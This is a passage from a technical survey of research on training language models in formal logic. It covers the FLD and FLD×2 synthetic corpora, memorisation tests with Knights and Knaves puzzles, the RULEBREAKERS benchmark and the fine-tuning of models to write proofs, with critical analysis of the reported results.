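Long proofs were a more serious problem for the argument. A model trained on axiom proofs of up to eight steps solved 95.9 per cent of one-step problems, 59.1 per cent of two-step problems and 23.7 per cent of three-step problems. From five steps on, it solved almost none. With if-then rules, a similar model still solved 37.7 per cent of eight-step problems. The researchers explain the difference by a rough count of the possible proofs. If there are A rules to choose from at each of d steps, the number of patterns grows as

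A^d.

For eight steps, two rules give 256 patterns, while ten rules give 100 million.

The score may understate the model's ability. The researchers describe the task as finding the one intended proof, but Juran and colleagues later found that many problems in the extended corpus have shorter proofs than the intended one. If the same is true of FLD, the scoring may have rejected some valid answers. Still, a model that can manage only two or three steps gains little from a complete set of rules, because deriving even the simple rule above takes three.

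The team also tested transfer to EntailmentBank, a set of proofs that people wrote to explain answers to science questions. After further training on EntailmentBank, a larger T5 solved 36.8 per cent of the dataset's easiest task without logic training, 39.4 per cent with RuleTaker and 39.2 per cent with FLD, averaged over six runs. Logic training helped a little, but FLD's axioms did no better than RuleTaker's if-then rules. Morishita and colleagues suggest that everyday reasoning moves in large steps, each of which would take many axioms to express.

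### The four design principles of FLD×2

For their next corpus, FLD×2 (Formal Logic Deduction Diverse), Morishita, Morio and colleagues combined the logical argument with lessons from earlier experiments. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) sets out the four principles they built it to follow.

**Arbitrary content.** If every example of modus ponens in the training data is about Alice or Bob, the examples fit both modus ponens and a rule that works only for sentences about Alice and Bob. People would assume modus ponens because it is simpler, but a neural network might learn the narrower rule. FLD×2 therefore draws its phrases from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

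**Negative examples.** A model trained only on valid steps gets no examples of conclusions that do not follow. In preliminary experiments, models trained to derive H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" often derived H when they had only F. To counter this, FLD×2 includes adversarial distractors, which are facts that lack only one part needed to derive a conclusion.

**Varied rules and depths.** Proofs have one to eight steps and use about 50 rules, including the axioms and derived rules such as the one that combines two implications. The earlier design relied on the axioms alone, since they are complete and make derived rules unnecessary. The team added derived rules because models had such difficulty with long proofs.

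The same implication may appear as "If F, then G", "F leads to G" or "F results in G", so that the model does not learn to depend on one wording.

The Peter problem shows how an adversarial distractor works. One of its facts is "if the hamburger runs, Peter answers". The generator can add a condition to produce the distractor "if the hamburger runs and the tide turns, Peter answers". While the original fact is present, the distractor is harmless, because Peter answers whether or not the tide turns. If the generator deletes the original fact to make an "unknown" problem, the model can still prove that the hamburger runs, but the only remaining rule about Peter also requires the tide to turn. The model can't prove that it does, so the correct answer is "unknown", but a model that overlooks this condition will answer "proved".

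The next table compares FLD×2 with the corpora the team tested against it. PARARULE-Plus is a larger variant of RuleTaker with more multi-step problems.

| Corpus | Vocabulary | Distractors | Rules | Steps | Phrasings per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | up to 100 | random | 2 | 1 to 5 | a few |
| PARARULE-Plus | up to 100 | random | 2 | 1 to 5 | a few |
| FLD | about 15,000 | random | 13 | 1 to 8 | 10 to 100 |
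| FLD×2 | about 100,000 | adversarial | about 50 | 1 to 8 | 10 to 100, more than FLD |

The table follows the team's classification, which exaggerates one contrast. Not all of FLD's distractors were random, because the 2023 generator already made some by altering a formula the proof needed.

### Additional Logic Training on LLaMA-3.1

Morishita and colleagues call their method Additional Logic Training. The model goes once through 100,000 generated problems and learns to write the proof and the label. They applied it to LLaMA-3.1 8B and 70B and tested the models on 31 benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, coding, natural language inference (judging whether one passage supports another), common sense and science. Most scores are averages over five runs. These are some of the 70B model's results, in per cent:

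| Test | Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | Generated facts and rules | 49.6 | 81.6 |
| LogicNLI | Generated facts and rules | 34.9 | 50.9 |
| FOLIO | Logic problems by experts | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| LogiQA, later edition | Civil service examination | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| ReClor | Business school admission test | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 32.3 | 42.6 |

The score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, did not change.

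The two tests that improved most, RobustLR and LogicNLI, are also the closest to the training data. In a typical RobustLR problem, the model is told that Fiona is white and Dave is blue, is given rules such as "Charlie is white if Dave is blue", and must decide whether a statement follows. LogicNLI extends RuleTaker with further logical operators. The average over the nine logic tests rose by 8.7 points, from 57.4 to 66.1 per cent. If each test counts equally, RobustLR and LogicNLI account for about three fifths of the rise, and the other seven tests gained 4.3 points on average.

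Some of the transfer is broader than that. The 5.1-point gain on LogiQA's examination questions is much larger than the 1.23 points that Wan and colleagues obtained with LogicAsker, and it would have been detectable even on the 651 questions they used. Scores on FOLIO rose by 7.8 points, although its problems have the same three kinds of answer as the corpus.

The ReClor result is harder to interpret. Its questions have four options, so 33.7 per cent is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which is odd for a model that scored 64.3 per cent on LogiQA's similar questions. The score may understate the model's ability because of how the test posed its questions.

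HumanEval has 164 tasks, so the gain of about 10 points is 17 more tasks solved. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5.3 points. The gain is just under two standard errors, so the true effect could be much smaller than 10 points. The score for the whole group of coding tests rose by 6.2 points, which makes some real improvement more likely.

### Forgetting during logic training

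Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of text can damage a model's other abilities. To limit this, Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, an optimizer that penalises the model's parameters for moving away from their pretrained values. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) + (γ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L is the usual training loss, θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value before the training began, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

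The researchers tested training without this penalty only on PARARULE-Plus. The 8B model's overall average fell from 47.9 per cent before training to 43.5 per cent without the penalty, but rose to 48.1 per cent with it. The 70B model's average fell less without the penalty, from 60.0 to 58.8 per cent, and rose to 60.4 per cent with it. It is therefore unknown how much training on FLD×2 would lower the average under an ordinary optimizer.

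The 8B results do not fit well with Morishita and colleagues' suspicion that the invented facts in logic corpora displace the model's knowledge of real ones. Without the penalty, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.3 to 64.9 per cent, and its average on science and common sense rose slightly. Its mathematics score fell much further, from 39.6 to 29.1 per cent, and its BBH score fell from 36.5 to 6.3 per cent when it had to write out its reasoning without worked examples in the prompt. The model seems to have kept its knowledge of facts but lost some of its ability to work through a problem or to present an answer in the expected form.

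### What the comparisons between corpora show

The overall and logic averages, again in per cent, show how much of the benefit depends on FLD×2's design:

| Training | 8B, all tests | 8B, logic | 70B, all tests | 70B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 42.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 48.1 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| RuleTaker | 50.1 | 46.8 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| FLD | 51.9 | 51.6 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
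| FLD×2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 64.4 | 66.1 |

RuleTaker follows none of the four principles closely, yet training on it raised the 8B model's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 for FLD×2, and the 70B model's by 2.7 points, compared with 4.4. The larger vocabulary, adversarial distractors, derived rules and additional phrasings that FLD×2 adds to FLD together contributed only 0.1 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model.

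The four principles explain the gap between RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus even less well. The two corpora are the same on every feature in the team's classification, but RuleTaker raised the 8B model's average by 2.2 points and PARARULE-Plus raised it by 0.2. Some factor outside the principles must matter about as much as all the differences between RuleTaker and FLD combined.

A statistical shortcut may be part of the answer. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) found that every PARARULE-Plus question with the answer "false" contains the word "not", and no question with the answer "true" does. For example, one problem says that a bear is fierce and awful, gives rules that imply it is obese, then strong, then heavy, and asks whether the bear is not heavy. A model can answer "false" from the word "not" without applying the rules. Small models that Lin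 and colleagues trained from scratch easily reached 100 per cent on the original data, so the researchers had to rewrite some of the rules to make it a useful test. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Additional Logic Training also requires the steps of the proof, which the shortcut does not supply.

Morishita and colleagues tested their principles more directly by making five versions of FLD×2, each without one feature. Removing all distractors lowered the logic average by 2.3 points, and using two rules instead of about 50 lowered it by 1.8. Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words or using one phrasing per formula did not lower it. The version without adversarial distractors had no random ones either, so the result does not show that adversarial distractors are better than random ones.

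The researchers nevertheless conclude that every principle is indispensable. Removing the large vocabulary or the varied phrasing lowered the average over all the tests, but mostly because the science and common-sense scores fell by about 2 points. Those scores fell by a similar amount in all five versions, whichever feature was missing. RuleTaker lacks the large vocabulary and most of the other features, yet training on it slightly raised the same scores. The drop therefore more likely comes from some other difference in how the team trained or tested the five versions.

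The evidence supports two of the four principles, distractors and varied rules. Distractors also helped in the 2023 experiments, where a T5 model trained with them solved 66.8 per cent of problems that contained distractors, compared with 56.7 per cent for a model trained without them. Varied phrasing again made almost no difference, with averages of 70.7 per cent with it and 70.4 per cent without. Morishita and colleagues reasoned that pretraining had already shown the models many ways to say "if". *LogiNumSynth* criticises earlier corpora for their limited templates and varies its own wording with hundreds of templates and a language model, but these results give little reason to expect much from further variety.

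The same may be true of vocabulary. The model trained with only 100 words did not do worse on other logic tests, as it should have if it had learned modus ponens only for those words. Bertolazzi and colleagues likewise found that training on syllogisms with invented words transferred to real ones. Pretrained models seem to learn the general rule from fairly narrow examples, so the worry about Alice and Bob may apply mainly to models trained from scratch.

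### Better logic or a better answer format?

Training on 100,000 problems with the same layout also teaches a model to answer in a consistent way, which could account for some of the benchmark gains.

BBH gives the clearest evidence that a higher score need not mean better logic. Before the additional training, the 8B model scored 44.9 per cent with three examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, but 8.2 per cent with no examples. It could evidently do many of the tasks but did not give its answers in the format the scoring required. Training on RuleTaker raised the score without examples to 13.7 per cent, while FLD×2 raised it to only 11.3 per cent. If better logic had caused the gains, FLD×2 should have raised the score more than RuleTaker did.

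The 70B model shows a similar pattern when it writes out its reasoning. Without examples in the prompt, training on FLD×2 raised its BBH score from 50.1 to 60.8 per cent, and training on RuleTaker alone raised it to 59.2. With three worked examples, which demonstrate the format, FLD×2 raised the score only from 82.1 to 83.6 per cent.

Training on FLD×2 raised the 70B model's coding average from 46.2 to 52.4 per cent. Training on PARARULE-Plus raised it to 49.2 per cent, about half as large a gain, though it improved the model's logic average by just 0.3 points. This suggests that about half of the coding gain from FLD×2 may not depend on better logic.

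Format cannot explain all of the gains, because FLD and RuleTaker both train the model to write steps followed by a label, yet FLD raised the 8B logic average by 8.8 points and RuleTaker by 4.0. The 8B model's BBH score with written reasoning also improved more when the prompt contained examples (61.9 to 65.3 per cent) than when it did not (36.5 to 38.7 per cent), the opposite of what happened at 70B. The most likely explanation is that FLD's richer rules and distractors account for much of its extra gain on logic tests, while answering habits account for a good part of the gains elsewhere. Training the same model on problems with their proofs shuffled, to keep the layout but remove the logic, would separate the two effects.

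### Uses of the corpus by other researchers

Hitachi, where most of the team worked, released the corpora, the training scripts and the generator. Other groups have since used FLD to train and test models. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), for example, uses it as one of four main datasets for measuring biases in how models answer.

The closest thing to an independent check of the training comes from *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 9,500 FLD problems, with proofs of up to 15 steps, and 3,200 problems from ProntoQA, a corpus of short deductions about invented categories. With proofs written in plain English, the model's accuracy on new FLD problems rose from 31.7 to 67.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 77.2 per cent on the same test without this fine-tuning.

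Accuracy on Multi-LogiEval, a separate test of four-step and five-step deductions, rose from 40.5 to 71.3 per cent. This gain probably overstates the transfer, because the test has only two possible answers and the model started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It must have had trouble with something besides logic, perhaps with giving a usable answer. Worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised its score to 59.4 per cent, which is about 19 of the 31 points gained.

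The model's accuracy on FOLIO rose from 54.7 to 57.1 per cent. That is five more correct answers out of 203, well within the range of chance. Morishita and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.8 points on FOLIO, but with a 70B model, about ten times as many FLD-style problems and no ProntoQA data. The smaller experiment therefore neither contradicts their result nor confirms that the training helps on problems written by people.

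## Memorised puzzles and over-applied rules: tests on fine-tuned models (2024 to 2026)

Researchers can test what a fine-tuned model has learned by changing a problem after training so that a memorised answer or an over-learned habit leads to a mistake. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with logic puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They found that the same training made models memorise puzzles and get better at new ones. Other researchers have changed the facts behind an argument, the rule to be learned, or only the wording.

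### One puzzle with one word changed

A Knights and Knaves puzzle has two kinds of character. Knights make only true statements, knaves make only false ones, and the solver must work out who is which. In one of Xie and colleagues' puzzles, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

Suppose Oliver is a knave. Jacob's claim then amounts to saying that Jacob is a knave too. Neither a knight nor a knave can say this of himself, because it would be a lie from a knight and the truth from a knave. So Oliver must be a knight, which means his claim is true and Jacob is a knave.

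Suppose one word is changed, so that Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a *knight*. Jacob's claim is unchanged, so Oliver is still a knight for the same reason, but Oliver's claim now makes Jacob a knight too. A model that recalls the old answer will get Jacob wrong, while a model that works through the claims will solve both versions.

A solution for N people has to satisfy

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N),

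where Bᵢ means that person i is a knight and Sᵢ is that person's claim. This is a satisfiability problem, like the ones that Richardson and Sabharwal translated into English. Xie and colleagues' program tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. It can also write out a solution that considers one person at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

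The program then makes altered versions of each puzzle. Some replace a claim, or part of one, so that the solution changes but the difficulty stays about the same. Others change only the language, by using unusual names, reordering the claims, or replacing knights and knaves with pairs such as angels and devils.

### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as

accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

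where the consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after one claim changes, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The score is the proportion of all puzzles that the model can solve only in their original form.

A careless model can also get a positive score. If it solves any puzzle, original or altered, with probability p, and its errors are independent, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The researchers found scores of about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, too high for carelessness alone to explain. Scores were also generally lower on test puzzles, which the models could not have memorised.

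These results come from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each model for each puzzle size, from two to eight people, usually on 1,000 puzzles. Some copies learned only the answers, and others also learned the written steps. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best untuned models of the time solved at most 70 per cent of two-person puzzles and 11 per cent of eight-person ones.

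Changes to the logic produced higher memorisation scores than most changes to the language. The exception among the language changes was a version in which knaves tell the truth and knights lie. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the puzzle stated the new definitions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful because the word has good associations.

### How a model can memorise and improve

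The fine-tuned models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256, and memorisation can't explain the result because there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size.

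Memorisation and reasoning can grow together. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 per cent of its training puzzles, but fails on 70 per cent of those after they are changed. It has memorised 28 per cent of all the puzzles and solves 12 per cent consistently. Later it solves 95 per cent and fails on 45 per cent of those after a change, so it has memorised about 43 per cent and solves about 52 per cent consistently. Both shares have grown because the share it could not solve at all fell from 60 to 5 per cent. Llama 3 followed this pattern during training. Its memorisation score rose, but it failed on a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed.

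Fine-tuning reinforces whatever makes the right answer more probable. A model can learn a general method that helps with many puzzles and memorise answers where the method fails. The two may share some internal mechanisms. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained models on addition and relational problems, some with wrong labels. When the models gave a memorised wrong answer, they still computed the intermediate results of the correct reasoning.

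It is less clear how general the learned method was. Whenever X claims that Y is a knight if and only if X is a knight, Y must be a knight, so Jacob's claim makes Oliver a knight whatever anyone else says. A model could learn this pattern and use it in puzzles of any size, without being able to solve puzzles that lack it. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models learned such "shortcut rules". All their puzzles also came from one generator, so the tests did not include the kind of sampling change that made BERT fail on SimpleLogic.

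The researchers looked for further evidence inside Llama 3 by fitting a linear classifier to its internal activations for 200 true and 200 false statements about a puzzle. The classifier separated true from false almost perfectly in the middle layers, but this is weak evidence because they measured its accuracy on the same statements they had fitted it to. Each set of activations has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 such points, whatever their labels. However, the same procedure worked much less well on the untuned model, which suggests that training did change how the model represents the statements.

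In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on wrong answers. For each puzzle, they picked a random number of people, from one to all of them, and reversed their identities. Llama 3 still improved on new puzzles. The researchers suggest that it learned from the identities that were still correct. But if every number was equally likely, an average of three identities in a five-person puzzle were wrong, so most of the labels were wrong. Some of the gain may instead come from practice with the answer format, although the test prompt already included an example of it. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, did not improve after training on wrong answers to five-person puzzles, and it became worse at some easier puzzles.

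Damaging the written steps is a better test of whether their logic matters. GPT-4o-mini learned more slowly and less well when one step in each solution came from another puzzle, and shuffling the steps did more harm. The logic of the steps therefore contributed something beyond their format. Morishita and colleagues could not show this with their FLD experiments. Even the model trained on shuffled steps improved, though, perhaps because the final answers were still correct.

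Knights and Knaves has since become a common task for reinforcement learning, in projects such as Logic-RL and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026).

### Valid arguments that people reject

A model can also apply a rule where most people would not. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built 12,800 pairs of arguments to test for this. One pair works like this:

- **Ordinary argument:** Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany. She is not in Germany. Therefore she is in Stockholm.
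- **Rulebreaker:** Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. She is not in Sweden. Therefore she is in Stockholm.

Both arguments are disjunctive syllogisms, so both are valid. But anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will see that the second conclusion contradicts the second premise. Other pairs use modus tollens, or categories such as trumpets and brass instruments. In three psychological studies with 28 to 80 participants, people generally avoided such conclusions, and in one study they did so more often when they were familiar with the places.

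Chan and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model accepts the ordinary argument and rejects the rulebreaker. Random guessing therefore scores 25 per cent, and a model that accepts every argument scores zero.

They tested a publicly available version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that someone else had fine-tuned on propositional logic. They also tested GPT-3.5 with two formal-logic methods. LogicLM translates the problem into symbols and passes it to a solver, while SymbolicCoT has the language model reason with the symbols itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

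| Model | Both in the pair | Rulebreakers | Ordinary arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before logic training | 60.7 | 65.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after logic training | 19.0 | about 20 | about 97 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 50.8 | 90.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 65.4 | 71.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with LogicLM | 30.8 | 32.6 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 with SymbolicCoT | 9.5 | 10.5 | 91.3 |

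Logic training made Llama slightly better on ordinary arguments and much worse on rulebreakers. But answering "yes" to a rulebreaker is correct in classical logic if the question is whether the premises entail the conclusion. Adding the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden doesn't change the answer, because it makes the premises contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

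But Chan and colleagues presented the second premise as fact and asked these models whether the conclusion was correct given the context and commonsense knowledge, not whether the premises entailed it. If Anne is not in Sweden, she cannot be in Stockholm, so the right answer is "no". The fine-tuned model's answer followed a valid rule, but the model did not do what the prompt asked.

Logic training often rewards models for judging arguments only by their form. The problems in FLD have arbitrary content so that models will ignore what the sentences are about. Bertolazzi and colleagues counted it as a success when LLaMA-3 learned to accept valid syllogisms with false conclusions. A model that learns this habit will do well on those tests and badly on rulebreakers, unless its training also covers questions where the content matters.

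The results do not prove that the model was following rules, because every argument in the dataset has a valid form. A model that had become more inclined to say "yes" would produce the same pattern. Adding invalid arguments about the same places would separate the two explanations. The test also covers only one fine-tuned model, whose training Chan and colleagues did not control.

Logic training is not the only cause of this behaviour. In the main experiment, which did ask about entailment and similar relations, GPT-4o accepted every ordinary argument but rejected only 15.1 per cent of the rulebreakers. When the prompt mentioned commonsense knowledge, it rejected 31.9 per cent.

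### Does training carry over to new rules?

Two studies from 2025 fine-tuned models to infer rules from examples and then tested them on rules that were not in the training data. In *MatheMagic*, training on eight alterations of arithmetic mostly did not help models with a ninth. One alteration negates every result, so that 123 + 10 becomes −133. Another swaps two digits in both the question and the answer.

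Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had more success in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. Their task uses objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and an invented word such as "wudsy". The model sees which objects are wudsy and has to decide whether the next ones are. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or "the same shape as a yellow object". They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers for 92 rules and tested it on 20 others. It predicted people's answers to the unseen rules about as well as a version trained on all 112 rules, and much better than the untuned model.

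This transfer depended on shared components. Two further rules were about whether an object's shape had the majority or minority colour, an idea that appeared in none of the 112 rules. The fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one on these two rules. Adding the minority rule to the training raised the fit to people's answers on the majority rule only from 0 to 0.22, where 1 is a perfect fit.

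The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | *MatheMagic* | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in training | 8 | 92 |
| Rules held out | 1 at a time | 20 together |
| Familiar meanings | Changed | Kept |
| Answer | A number | Yes or no |
| Measure | Correct answers | Fit to people's answers |
| Comparison | A different version of the model, trained to follow instructions | The same model before fine-tuning |

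The most important difference is probably how much the held-out rules share with the practised ones. Most of Loo and colleagues' held-out rules combined colours, shapes and logical words that the model had practised with. Negating a result and swapping digits have much less in common, so practising one helps little with the other. The exception in MatheMagic also partly fits this explanation. Accuracy on negation rose by 31.3 points when that rule was held out, perhaps because it only requires adding a minus sign to an ordinary answer.

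In MatheMagic, models without fine-tuning learned a new symbol much more easily than a new meaning for an old one. When "+" and other signs stood for different operations, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 19 per cent with 64 examples in its prompt. When letters replaced the signs, it scored 72.4 per cent. The models that could not adapt to lying knights may have had the same problem. Loo and colleagues' task avoids this problem because "blue" and "circle" keep their usual meanings.

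MatheMagic's model also did poorly on the rules it had trained on. After training on all nine, its accuracy on new problems was 21.4 points lower for swapped digits and 14.3 points lower for rotated digits than that of the instruction-trained version. So it failed on held-out rules partly because it hadn't learned the trained ones. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of starting model, since the fine-tuning began from a version of Qwen without instruction training.

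Loo and colleagues' result is weakened by a held-out rule that was equivalent to one in the training set. The held-out rule was "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two conditions holds, and the training rule was "not (circle xor blue)". Both pick out blue circles and objects that are neither blue nor circles, so the model only had to recognise a rule it had already practised. A stricter test would exclude every equivalent version of a held-out rule from the training set.

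Their measure also gives a higher score to models that reproduce human mistakes, so a better fit does not necessarily mean better reasoning. A version of Gemma trained on the correct labels was 92.7 per cent accurate towards the end of each rule's examples, but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The version trained on people's answers explained 84.8 per cent.

Loo and colleagues think fine-tuning is more likely to have changed how readily Gemma used concepts it already had than to have taught it new ones. The untuned model was already about as accurate as people, and the fine-tuned model stayed near chance on some rules that people could learn. Their results support the hope behind FLD that practice with basic components will help with new combinations. But their model had to find a rule from examples, while in FLD the model is given the facts and has to produce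 a proof.

### How much rewording alone matters

A model may also fail on a changed problem because the new version is harder to read. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 reworded or disguised problems. The study did not fine-tune any models, so its results show how sensitive general-purpose models are to wording before any logic training.

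One of LogiQAte's four tasks changes only the wording of its problems. It uses equivalence laws to rewrite the premises of 272 logic problems based on FOLIO. The other three also change the work needed to solve the problems, by adding relationships to family puzzles, adding detours to walking routes, and turning some number series into strings of code. The table therefore shows only the reworded logic problems, with the percentage answered correctly when the prompt had no worked examples.

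| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 61 |

GPT-5 went from the best score on the original problems to the worst on the reworded ones. The standard error for its reworded score is about 3 points, so the drops are too large to be chance. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

One extreme rewording turns "humans are mammals" into a denial that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. The two aren't strictly equivalent. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence also implies that something is not an animal. This extra claim can't invalidate a conclusion that already followed, and two human testers scored up to 99 per cent, so faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

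Rewording a puzzle can also improve models' answers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Models often gave the solution to the original puzzle, because the familiar wording prompted a memorised answer. When the researchers put the same trivial problem in an unfamiliar setting, all nine models improved, by 5 to 19 points on a subset of 64 problems.

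One change of wording can therefore both make a problem harder to read and remove a cue that misleads the model. Researchers also need to test the untuned model on the altered problems to learn what fine-tuning contributed. Xie and colleagues' comparison between training and test puzzles serves a similar purpose, because an alteration that only made puzzles harder should affect both sets equally.

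## Training models to write proofs, in symbols or in English (2025)

A complete proof is more direct evidence of how a model reaches its answers than a test on altered problems, because a program can check every step. In 2025 several groups trained models on proofs or on problems written in formal languages. Some models learned to write short proofs reliably or improved on other logic tests, but models trained on proofs by contradiction did not get better at reasoning in general.

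A model is very unlikely to guess a valid proof, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Statistical shortcuts also help less in learning proofs than in learning labels, because few surface cues reveal which premises to combine next. But supervised fine-tuning uses the proof checker only before training, to ensure that the examples are valid, and afterwards, to mark the model's own proofs.

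A model's scores for final answers and for proofs can differ widely. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) note that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5 per cent on AIME, which checks only final answers, but scored 6 per cent on one of their proof-writing tasks. They also found that models often write invalid steps but reject the same steps when asked about them separately.

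### Random proofs in Boolean logic

Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained models on a very small part of propositional logic, also known as Boolean logic. Its formulas contain only variables and "if ... then", written as an arrow. The only inference rule is modus ponens, and a proof may also use two axioms at any point:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
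- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

A, B and C can stand for any formulas. People find proofs in this style hard to follow, but Xia and colleagues expected a model to learn a small set of rules more easily. Unlike FLD's axioms, these two are not enough to prove every valid formula, but every problem in the dataset comes with a proof.

The generator works backwards from a random goal, h. It picks a random formula f, and h then follows from f and "f → h" by modus ponens. For each of these two formulas, it either repeats the process or makes the formula an assumption of the problem. A formula that matches an axiom needs no further support. Working backwards is fast because the program never has to search the proof so far for two formulas that modus ponens can combine.

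Xia and colleagues then vary the proofs with a method called Template Transformation, which replaces each variable throughout a proof with a formula. The table shows their proof that p → r follows from p → q and q → r. In the transformed version, p becomes (a → b), q becomes a, and r becomes (b → a).

| Step | Original | Transformed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q → r) → (p → (q → r)) | (a → (b → a)) → ((a → b) → (a → (b → a))) | Axiom 1 |
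| 2 | q → r | a → (b → a) | Assumption |
| 3 | p → (q → r) | (a → b) → (a → (b → a)) | Modus ponens, 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r)) | ((a → b) → (a → (b → a))) → (((a → b) → a) → ((a → b) → (b → a))) | Axiom 2 |
| 5 | (p → q) → (p → r) | ((a → b) → a) → ((a → b) → (b → a)) | Modus ponens, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | p → q | (a → b) → a | Assumption |
| 7 | p → r | (a → b) → (b → a) | Modus ponens, 5 and 6 |

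The formulas look very different, but the reasons in the last column stay the same. A model trained on both versions should rely less on particular formulas and more on the pattern they share. The transformation can also make a problem easier. Here the assumption in step 2 has become an instance of axiom 1, so the proof no longer needs to assume it.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters on 9,000 proofs, using LoRA. Their checker accepted any valid proof in the right notation. These are the percentages of correct proofs, with 50 test problems at each depth for the fine-tuned models:

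| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 67 | 48 | 26 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| Llama 1B, with Template Transformation | 54 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 78 | 40 | 28 |
| Llama 8B, with Template Transformation | 98 | 66 | 32 |

GPT-4o's scores are averages over prompts with one to nine examples, and Xia and colleagues round its 67 per cent to 70 in their introduction. With Template Transformation, the larger model solved 10 more problems at depth 7, 13 more at depth 10 and only two more at depth 13. The difference at depth 13 could easily be chance. The program applied the transformation while preparing each batch, so the model may also have seen a greater variety of formulas, which could explain part of the gain.

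GPT-4o was not trained for the task, unlike the model it is compared with. Without fine-tuning, the Llama models solved almost nothing, partly because the checker rejects any mistake in notation. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore comes from learning the required notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker tolerates small notation errors for this reason. General-purpose models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o. On the simplest proof-writing task in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent.

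### Why accuracy falls so quickly

In the examples that Xia and colleagues print, depth counts the lines of the written proof, so a depth of 7 is less demanding than it sounds. Their depth-7 example has three assumptions, two uses of modus ponens, and two lines that repeat the results. The nine depths they tested, from 4 to 28, are consistent with each inference adding three lines. If so, the 98 per cent score is for proofs with two inference steps, and the 32 per cent score is for proofs with four.

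The decline looks worse when compared with what independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, a model that solves 98 per cent of two-step proofs should solve about 96 per cent of four-step proofs. But deeper proofs also contain longer formulas, because each backward step can put the current formula inside a larger one. The model may therefore fail at copying and matching long formulas rather than at choosing the next inference.

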